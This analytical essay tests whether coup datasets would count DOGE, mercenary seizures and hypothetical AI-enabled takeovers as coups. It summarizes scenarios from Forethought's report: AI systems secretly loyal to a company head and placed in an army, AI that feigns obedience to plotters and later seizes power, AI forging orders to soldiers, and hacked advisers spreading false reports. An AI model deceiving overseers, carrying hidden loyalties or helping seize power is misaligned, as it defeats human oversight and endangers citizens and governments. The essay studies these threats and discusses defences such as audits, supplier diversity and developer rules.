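On 20 January 2025, President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) by executive order. Despite its name, it was an office under the president, not a cabinet department. Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, kept his companies while he served as a special government employee, a temporary category that normally allows 130 days of work a year. DOGE staff gained access to the Treasury's payment systems, pushed for mass dismissals, and helped dismantle USAID, the foreign aid agency. Musk left at the end of May.

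The historian Timothy Snyder called this a coup in February 2025. He argued that Musk's people had taken control of the government's computer systems without the right to, and that Americans would have recognized a coup at once if armed men had occupied the same buildings. Nobody had elected Musk, the Senate hadn't confirmed him, and Congress had established USAID by law and set its budget.

Other historians refused to call DOGE a coup. Trump had won an election, had chosen Musk himself and could dismiss him at any time. Nobody tried to remove the president, and Musk gave up his post on schedule. In their view, DOGE may have broken laws on spending, privacy and appointments, but courts can deal with that, and calling it a coup makes the word less useful when someone does overthrow a government.

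The disagreement is partly about who made the decisions. The White House told a court in February that Musk was an adviser with no authority to make decisions himself, yet Trump told Congress in March that Musk headed DOGE. That month a federal judge found that Musk had probably exercised powers that the Constitution reserves for properly appointed officers. An appeals court suspended the judge's order ten days later because it wasn't convinced that Musk, rather than the officials who approved the cuts, had made the decisions.

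Powell and Thyne's rule excludes the case regardless of who was in charge, because Trump remained the chief executive and Musk worked for him. Musk's temporary post formally makes him a state insider, but the rule also requires an attempt to unseat the president. The Marshalls' definition excludes the case for a similar reason. The Center for Systemic Peace does list a coup on Trump's inauguration day, but for Trump's conduct, not Musk's.

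Only the Cline Center's definition offers much support for Snyder's argument, because it covers efforts to displace the authority of Congress. A coder would have to find that DOGE's actions illegally or irregularly took away Congress's control over spending. Even then, if Musk was carrying out the president's wishes, the event would be a self-coup by Trump. It would be a coup by Musk only if he had seized powers that Trump hadn't given him, and Trump's public support for him makes that hard to argue.

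### Contractors and temporary officials as insiders

Powell and Thyne's phrase "within the state apparatus" leaves unclear whether it matters more to hold an office, as Musk did without an armed force, or to command an army, as Prigozhin did without an office. Their examples suggest that insiders are formal members of the state, but a contractor can do a soldier's job for years without becoming one.

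Belonging to an official chain of command is a better test of whether someone was a state insider than receiving state money. Prigozhin's catering business also depended on government contracts, and no coder would call its cooks state insiders.

After the 1978 coup, Denard stayed in the Comoros and ran Abdallah's presidential guard. According to the Center for Systemic Peace, six guards killed Abdallah in November 1989, reportedly on Denard's orders. Foreign mercenaries had become part of the state's own security force, so the killing should meet Powell and Thyne's insider requirement, although a coder would also need evidence that the killers wanted to take over the government. SamuelRiv's copy lists a realized coup on 26 November that is probably this event, but it gives no type and wrongly records the leader as unharmed. Marshall's table lists no coup in the Comoros that year.

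If any government post makes someone an insider, a company owner with a 130-day appointment counts as one, but only until the appointment ends. A president could then change how a future event is coded by giving someone a title. Coders should therefore record when the person got the post and whether he used its powers in the seizure. A temporary official who uses his access to lock the president out of the government's systems is acting as an insider. If he sends his company's guards to the palace instead, his post plays little part in the seizure, although a literal reading of Powell and Thyne's rule would still count him as an insider.

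### Who led, and whose help they needed

In the table of codings, "Entry" means that the list, or SamuelRiv's copy of it, has a row matching the event, and "inferred" means that the code follows from the written rule.

| Event | Powell-Thyne list | Cline Center list | Systemic Peace list |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Honduras 1911** | Inferred: excluded as a rebellion | Inferred: realized coup, dissident or rebel | Inferred: rebel victory |
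| **Comoros 1995** | Inferred: excluded if Denard led, failed attempt if Comorian officers did | Entry: realized coup, no type | Entry: failed attempt, led by Denard |
| **Equatorial Guinea 2004** | Inferred: excluded | Entry: conspiracy, dissident | Entry: failed attempt |
| **Russia 2023** | Inferred: excluded unless Putin was the target | Inferred: attempted coup only if Putin was the target | Inferred: probably excluded |
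| **Musk 2025** | Inferred: excluded | Inferred: excluded unless Congress lost its authority; then probably a self-coup | Inferred: excluded |

Money and hired soldiers were seldom enough by themselves. Bonilla had a following in Honduras from his time as president, and Dávila left office through American mediation. Comorian soldiers helped Denard in 1995, but he couldn't hold the islands once France intervened. The plot against Obiang collapsed when Zimbabwe stopped the plane. Prigozhin had thousands of fighters, and the troops in Rostov declined to resist them, but nobody in Putin's inner circle visibly changed sides.

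Five well-known cases can't show how often private force succeeds, and they exclude any plot that was never discovered. The Comoros in 1978 is a partial exception to the need for inside help. Denard had the deposed president's support, but about 50 men were enough to overthrow the government of a small, poor state with weak armed forces. How much help a private attacker needs from insiders depends on how much force the state can use against him.

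## Whether a seizure of power by an AI developer would be a coup

Denard, Mann and Prigozhin all needed other people to fight for them. Some researchers expect advanced AI to remove that need. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report published by the research group Forethought in April 2025, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that a small group, or even one person, could use AI to take over a state, including an established democracy.

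"AI-Enabled Coups" argues that the most likely perpetrators are leaders of the most advanced AI projects, heads of state, and military officials. Only the military officials clearly fit Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup. Company heads are outside the state apparatus, and heads of state who also hold the main governing power can't unseat themselves.

Plotters and rulers have always depended on other people, who can refuse orders, resign or talk to reporters. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could remove this check. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey him alone. Someone at an AI company could build systems that an army tests and deploys without discovering that they are secretly loyal to him. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it for hacking, strategy or weapons design. All three would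 require AI far more capable than the systems available in April 2025.

### How Forethought uses the word

Davidson and colleagues don't formally define a coup, but they use the word to mean an illegitimate seizure of a state by one person or a small group, whoever they are. They also use it when a head of state gradually removes the checks on his power and finally dissolves the legislature. They call the result an "executive coup", another name for a self-coup.

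The Forethought report gives a figure of more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. The figure seems to come from Powell and Thyne, who count 227 successes in the same period and whose article is in the report's bibliography. But their definition is narrower than the report's. It leaves out self-coups and takeovers by outsiders, so the figure doesn't cover two of the three groups that the report warns about.

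The report also gives three examples of coups by very small forces: 150 soldiers in Gabon, 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and 10 in Ghana in 1981. The Gabon coup, which the report dates to 1963, happened in February 1964 and fails the seven-day test for success, because French troops restored President Léon M'Ba within about two days. The other two support the claim that a few soldiers can win if the rest of the army stays out, but they don't show that an army would stay out if a company attacked the government.

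### How later work sorts such events

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that automated armies could make coups more likely, whether by a country's enemies, people at the companies that build the military, or people who already hold political power. Powell and Thyne would exclude the first group as a foreign force and the second as outside the state. They would count the third only if ministers or officers moved against the chief executive, whereas the paper calls a seizure by that group a "self-coup". The Cline Center's definition could cover all three.

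*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) instead classifies seizures of power by intention. In an intentional seizure, a small group uses highly advanced AI to carry out a coup. In an unintentional one, governments become so dependent on AI for critical strategic work that the systems, or the people who control them, hold the real power. Someone who stole an AI system could also use it for a coup, according to the paper.

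*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), the most recent of these papers, is also the strictest. It uses Powell and Thyne's definition as its test for a coup. Under that test, AI systems can contribute to a coup, but coordination among them doesn't by itself make an event a coup. The paper treats "consolidation" separately and describes it as probably more plausible than a coup, because it doesn't require AI systems to form a coalition of their own. Limiting coups to those led by state insiders suits a paper about civilian control of the state, but it leaves the paper with no term for company-led takeovers.

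### Six scenarios under the three lists

The verdicts in the table are inferences from the datasets' written rules. They apply to cases where the perpetrators succeed and stay in power for more than a month, and where any company involved belongs to the country it takes over.

| Scenario | Powell-Thyne list | Cline Center list | Systemic Peace list |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Officers use AI-controlled forces to remove the president** | Successful coup | Realized military coup | Successful coup |
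| **A head of state uses loyal AI against the legislature and courts** | Excluded as a self-coup | Realized auto-coup | Not a coup; flagged as a self-coup if an autocratic regime follows |
| **A company head's systems, placed in the military, remove the president** | Excluded as a rebellion unless a state insider took part | Realized dissident coup | Successful coup only if the company head belongs to the political elite |
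| **A company removes the government with forces of its own** | Excluded as a rebellion | Realized coup, dissident or rebel | Probably a rebel victory |
| **A developer comes to control decisions while officials stay in office** | Excluded | Excluded unless someone took control suddenly, deliberately and irregularly | Excluded |
| **An AI system removes the government on no person's orders** | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

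### Officers and heads of state

The first scenario is easy to code. None of the definitions has a criterion about weapons, so officers who send robots to arrest a president would be coded the same way as officers who send troops.

Davidson and colleagues describe a version in which the army still consists mostly of people, but most of them consult the same AI adviser. The plotters hack it so that it tells everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. They then occupy key buildings and set up an interim government. The hack alone wouldn't satisfy Powell and Thyne, because nobody would have seen a move to take power. Occupying the buildings is visible, and it is the forceful act that the Marshalls require.

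Success could be harder to judge. Davidson and colleagues suggest that plotters might unwittingly rely on AI systems that only pretend to obey and later take power for themselves. On the Powell-Thyne list, the officers' coup would count as a success if the systems turned on the officers after ten days, but as a failure if they did so after three. Powell's current wording also lets the perpetrators' "agents" hold power for them, but systems secretly pursuing their own ends wouldn't be anyone's agents. A coder would probably learn of the deception only afterwards, if at all.

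In one of the report's head-of-state scenarios, a president and a few senior officials keep the best hacking systems for themselves. When the legislature opposes the president, he breaks into the military's AI systems, disables some, and uses the rest to impose martial law. He then disbands the legislature and declares himself sole leader. This is a self-coup, so Powell and Thyne would exclude it and the Cline Center would include it. It would also meet the Marshalls' requirement of an autocratic regime.

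AI could also let a president make a court powerless without closing it. The Cline Center's definition of an auto-coup includes illegal or extra-legal acts that "render powerless" the legislature or judiciary. Suppose AI systems had replaced the officials who carry out court orders, and the president told the systems to ignore the judges. The judges could still issue rulings, but the rulings would have no effect. A Cline Center coder could reasonably call that a realized auto-coup.

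Davidson and colleagues write about heads of state in general, but some heads of state have little power. If a ceremonial president used loyal AI to depose the prime minister, a state insider would have unseated the chief executive. Powell and Thyne would count that as a coup, as they do King Mahendra's removal of Nepal's prime minister in 1960.

### Company heads

In the third scenario, the army's own machines remove the president on the orders of someone outside the chain of command. Davidson and colleagues explain how this could happen. A company head orders his AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation makes its successors loyal to him too, and eventually an army deploys one of them.

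Whether this is a coup under Powell and Thyne's rule depends on whether an AI soldier is a member of the armed forces or a piece of equipment. The definition refers to the military and other elites, which in 2011 plainly meant people. An army robot belongs to the military and does a soldier's work, like a colonel bribed by a businessman. But a robot under an outsider's control is more like a stolen tank, and controlling it doesn't make the outsider a member of the military. The event is therefore a rebellion, a term the codebook uses mostly for challenges by people outside the state.

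That verdict depends on who was behind the seizure, which nobody would know at first. Reporters would watch military robots arrest the president, as in the first scenario, and a coder would reasonably record a coup. If investigators later traced the orders to the company, the coder would have to delete the entry. But if even one serving officer had knowingly helped to install the systems for this purpose, the perpetrators would include an insider, and the event would count as a coup after all.

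The Cline Center's rules avoid these difficulties because the dissident type includes business owners. A coder could use the "other" type until someone identified the company head.

On Marshall and Marshall's Systemic Peace list, the event is a coup only if the company head belongs to the "ruling or political elites". Someone who supplies the army's main systems and regularly advises ministers fits that description better than an ordinary billionaire does. If the coder decides that the company head is not part of these elites, none of the list's columns for other events fits well. The column for foreign invasions requires foreign armed forces, and the one for rebel victories requires a fight against forces loyal to the regime, so a takeover by machines that met no resistance would fit neither.

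In their fourth scenario, Davidson and colleagues imagine a company that automates its workforce and builds a huge base of factories and robots. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the company head has the robots make tiny drones to "neutralise" key officials and officers, then declares himself acting head of state.

Powell and Thyne would treat this as a rebellion, however quickly it happened. The Cline Center would count it as a realized coup, probably of the "dissident" type, because "rebel" describes an armed group already fighting the government. The Marshalls' treatment of Bolivia in 1952 suggests they would call it a rebel victory, although an attack that ended in one night would have little in common with the wars in that category.

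The verdicts change if the company is foreign. Under Powell and Thyne's rule, an American developer that overthrew the government of a smaller country would be an external force, so they would treat the takeover as an invasion rather than a coup. The Cline Center's foreign-backed type requires a foreign power, so its coders would face the same difficulty as with Denard's mercenaries.

The takeover could also happen without any visible act. Suppose the company head privately showed the president that she no longer controlled the army's machines, and she resigned, citing poor health. Powell and Thyne would exclude this even if a general had made the threat, because nobody visibly moved to take power. The Cline Center could record a forced resignation, but only if two sources reported it. The Marshalls' column for coerced resignations requires growing public discontent and demonstrations, so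 the event wouldn't fit there. All three datasets would probably omit this takeover, even though it had completely succeeded.

### Control without a takeover

In the fifth scenario, nobody removes the president. The government relies on one developer's AI for military plans, budgets and diplomacy. Officials approve the AI's recommendations because they can't check them, and they can't change suppliers without stopping much of the government's work.

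An AI developer might gain power through contracts that the government signs legally, without acting overtly or trying to overthrow the executive. Powell and Thyne's codebook has a separate column for each of these three features, and any of them could exclude the case. The Marshalls would exclude it because the executive would not have changed.

The Cline Center's definition comes closer to covering this case, because it includes efforts to displace a leader's authority even if the leader stays in office. But it requires the effort to be sudden and organized. Dependence that develops over years isn't sudden, and if the company merely sold a useful product, it made no organized effort to take power. *AI Behind Closed Doors* calls this kind of case an unintentional seizure.

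The case is different if the developer made its systems secretly loyal and then used them to steer the government. That is an organized effort, and it may be irregular even if it breaks no law. Davidson and colleagues want a separate rule against inserting secret loyalties because doing so may not be technically illegal. The Cline Center accepts extra-legal means, so a deliberate and sudden takeover of this kind could count as a realized coup. Powell and Thyne would still exclude it.

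Evidence of manipulation would be hard to find, because a minister who follows manipulated advice looks much like one who follows bad advice. A coder would also need a date for the attempt, and there might not be one if a company gained influence over five years.

The legality test matters much less in scenarios where someone removes the president, because killing or arresting a president is normally illegal even if the attackers built their weapons lawfully. It matters more when a head of state takes over slowly. In one Forethought scenario, AI helps a leader win landslide elections, watch the population and prosecute his opponents selectively. He then stages a cyberattack and blames a foreign power to justify emergency powers. Some of the early steps could be lawful, and a coder might not find a clear violation until the staged attack came to light or the leader dissolved the legislature.

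### An AI system acting alone

The sixth scenario fails all three definitions because each requires human perpetrators. The first of the Cline Center's five criteria, for example, is that "some person or persons" initiated the coup. This requirement excludes machines, although none of the definitions was written with machines in mind.

Whether a takeover counts as a coup is less obvious if the AI system gets people to act for it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) compares a sudden AI takeover with Chile in 1973, when the armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende. Allende could do little to stop them, although his coalition had raised its share of the vote from 36% to 44% six months earlier. The paper acknowledges that people carried out the whole coup in Chile, but finds it conceivable that an autonomous AI could organize a similar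 event remotely.

If an AI system persuaded generals like Chile's to overthrow a president, the overthrow would be a coup under Powell and Thyne's rule because the generals would be the ones who removed him. Iran in 1953 counts for the same reason, despite the CIA's role. The Cline Center should also count it as a military coup, because the generals would have started the operation even if the idea wasn't theirs. This agrees with the test in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, under which AI can contribute to a coup that people carry out.

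But Chile would be a poor comparison if the AI system controlled the weapons itself. Allende fell because the commanders chose to turn against him, and such a system could seize power without the commanders' support.

Some cases fall in between. Davidson and colleagues imagine a leader who thinks of a coup only after an AI system tells him that seizing power would best serve his goals and drafts a plan for it. He is still the initiator, because he decided to go ahead. An AI system might instead deceive soldiers with forged orders, so that they arrest the president believing they are stopping a coup. In most past coups, some of the soldiers didn't know what they were part of, but their commanders did. If nobody knew, no person initiated a coup, and the datasets should exclude the event.

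### When an AI executive becomes a state insider

The conclusions about company heads would change if they held state positions, and AI companies already have close ties to governments. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. An executive with such a contract is still only a supplier to the state, as Prigozhin was through his catering business.

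A military commission makes an executive a member of the military, at least formally. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its reserve to advise it part-time: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, a former research chief at OpenAI. Under a literal reading of Powell and Thyne's rule, all four became members of the military.

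This produces odd results. An executive who advises the army for a few weeks a year is an insider, while the head of his company, who could give orders to its AI systems, is an outsider. A retired general on the company's board would also be an outsider. Even a rule that required insiders to be serving soldiers with a public rank would include the executive and exclude the head of his company.

As with Musk's temporary post, it makes more sense to ask whether the executive used his position to seize power, for example by installing secretly loyal systems through his military access.

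If a government nationalized an AI company and made its managers public officials, the managers would become civilian members of the state, and an attempt by them to remove the president would be a coup attempt. The case is less clear if the government owns the company but leaves it under ordinary commercial management, because Powell and Thyne refer to civilian "members of government", which doesn't easily describe the head of a state-owned airline or oil company.

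Davidson and colleagues also point out that if the government controlled AI development closely enough, some senior officials would in effect become AI executives. They recommend that governments avoid a single centralized project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, and prefer public-private partnerships to nationalization. A partnership would be the hardest arrangement to code, because some of its managers would hold public office, others would work for the company, and all of them might have access to the same systems.

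### Whether to extend the word

The case for the narrow definition is that it keeps events comparable. Much coup theory is about how soldiers choose sides. Singh, for example, argues that a coup's outcome depends largely on who soldiers expect to win. A company with machines that follow its orders doesn't need to persuade soldiers, so researchers would learn little about why officers rebel or why other officers join them by adding its takeover to the Powell-Thyne list.

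But the same objection applies to the first scenario, which every list includes, because officers with obedient machines don't need to persuade other soldiers either. Once machines do most of the fighting, an officer's coup may have more in common with a company's than with the coup in Mali in 2020. Researchers who want comparable events may therefore have to ask whether human forces had to choose a side, as well as who gave the orders.

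The case for a wider definition is that the narrow one leaves out much of the danger. The insider rule is based on the assumption that an outsider usually needs a large force or inside help to overthrow a government. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could remove both needs. If they are right, a government that prepared only for coups in the narrow sense would monitor its generals but overlook the threat from companies that supply its AI.

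Some defenses against military coups should also work against a company trying to seize power. Governments have long divided their armed forces so that no single commander can take over, a practice called counterbalancing. Davidson and colleagues similarly recommend that military AI come from several suppliers instead of one. They warn that this would fail if all the suppliers used the same developer's AI to design their systems. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* adds the stricter condition that no single coalition should be able to disable every means of recovery. These measures work in much the same way whoever the attacker is, which is a good reason to study officers and company heads together.

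Extending the word "coup" to company-led takeovers does little harm if the dataset labels them, as the Cline Center already does, imperfectly, with its dissident type. Extending it to gradual dependence would do much more harm, because there may be no perpetrator, act or date, and two coders would seldom agree on what to enter. The dispute over whether to call Elon Musk's work for the US government a coup shows how quickly people can end up arguing about the word instead of the conduct. "Consolidation" is a better name for gradual dependence, and it doesn't suggest that the danger is smaller.

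### What historical rates can show

People who forecast AI-enabled coups look for a historical rate, which could be how often someone attempts a coup or how often an attempt succeeds. The Powell-Thyne list cannot provide either rate for company-led coups.

The list excludes company-led coups in which no insider takes part, so their absence from it is not evidence that they are rare. A list that accepted any perpetrator could provide such evidence. If its coders had examined 10,000 country-years (one country for one year each) and found no company-led attempts, statisticians could conclude with 95% confidence that the rate was below about 3 per 10,000 country-years, provided that the coders had found all the relevant events and the rate had stayed constant.

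The success rate of past coup attempts also doesn't show how likely the head of an AI company would be to succeed. About half the attempts on the Powell-Thyne list succeeded, but all of them involved soldiers or officials, who had access to the state's weapons and buildings and knew whom to approach. A company head might lack these advantages, or might have AI that more than made up for their absence.

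Powell and Thyne's file of rejected candidates is more useful because it has separate columns for rebellions and external attacks, but it ends in 2006. The Cline Center's dataset, which already includes some of those candidates, is the better place to start.

The Cline Center's dissident events could supply a small set of precedents. Althaus's 16% success rate for dissident coups is more relevant here than Powell and Thyne's 50%, but the dissident category covers many other kinds of people, so it isn't a rate for companies. A researcher would have to go through the events one at a time, which is feasible because the Cline Center publishes a 365-page document listing the sources for every event.

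For each event, the researcher could record separately whether a business owner paid for the attempt, led it, or was meant to take office. In the 2004 plot in Equatorial Guinea, for example, investors only provided money, while the business leader Pedro Carmona briefly took office in Venezuela in 2002. The researcher should also check events with other labels, because a coder may have recorded only the soldiers a company hired or persuaded.

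The estimated success rate would probably be very uncertain. If the search found five company-led attempts and one had succeeded, the estimate would be 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 72%. The cases might be more useful for showing how such attempts began and what stopped them.

Even a complete record would come mostly from countries unlike the United States and China, where the most advanced AI developers are. Denard's successes, for example, were in a poor island state with a tiny army. Davidson and colleagues note that coups have traditionally been rare in stable democracies and tend to happen in countries that mix democracy with autocracy, but they argue that AI could change this. Past coups can't confirm or refute that argument, because no company has ever had the capabilities they describe. A forecast could still start from historical rates, but it would depend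 mostly on judgments about future AI and how well governments control it.

### Developers' own rules on illegitimate power

An AI developer has to decide what its systems should refuse to do before anyone knows whether an event will count as a coup. Davidson and colleagues recommend writing rules into model specs, documents that describe how an AI system should behave and that developers use in training. Under these rules, AI systems would, among other things, follow the law and refuse to help anyone insert secret loyalties or get around a developer's security. They also propose that private companies should develop weapons capable of enabling a coup only under government oversight.

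Anthropic's equivalent is its constitution for Claude, its AI model. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic instructs Claude not to help any individual or small group, explicitly including Anthropic, gain extreme power illegitimately. The reasoning is close to Forethought's. Past seizures of power needed the cooperation of many people, and Anthropic wants Claude to refuse as some of those people would have. The constitution absolutely prohibits Claude from helping in the most extreme cases.

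The constitution lists three questions for judging whether power is legitimate. The first is whether the person gained it through a process that people widely recognize as fair, or through fraud, coercion, deception or evading legal limits. The second is whether the power is still subject to real checks, such as courts and elections, and whether others can undo it later. The third is whether the person is acting openly.

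This test is wider than any of the three coup definitions. It applies equally to a general, a president and a company head, whether or not they are insiders. It doesn't require an attack on the chief executive, a visible act or a change of leader. A developer that secretly used its systems to control ministers would fail all three questions, though neither Powell and Thyne nor the Marshalls would count the event. A government's open dependence on a developer through fair contracts could still raise a concern under the question about checks. An AI system that seized power for itself falls mainly under a different part of the constitution, under which Claude should not undermine human oversight or seek power without authorization.

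The wider test would make a poor coding rule, because fairness, accountability and openness are matters of degree. Two careful coders could easily disagree about a president who won a fair election and then weakened the courts by legal means. Coders need a rule that gives the same result whoever applies it to the same facts, even if it leaves out some dangerous events. Anthropic has more reason to accept vague boundaries, because its aim is to prevent harm and a coup may be impossible to reverse.

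An AI system also has less information than a coder. The coder can wait for court records and sworn testimony, as the Cline Center did after January 6, while the system may see only one small task. Davidson and colleagues warn that people could mislead the system about recent events, and that some preparations for a coup look like ordinary lobbying or security work. They therefore want developers to log how people use their systems and review the logs for patterns that can't be seen in any single conversation.

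The main weakness of such rules is that the developer writes them. Davidson and colleagues observe that internal company policies are easier to adopt than laws but easier to remove. A company head who planned to seize power could train a separate version of the model without the prohibition, or give the public version a secret loyalty while leaving the published rules unchanged. They recommend that outside auditors examine the model, its training data and the training code, and that security measures restrict everyone, including senior executives.
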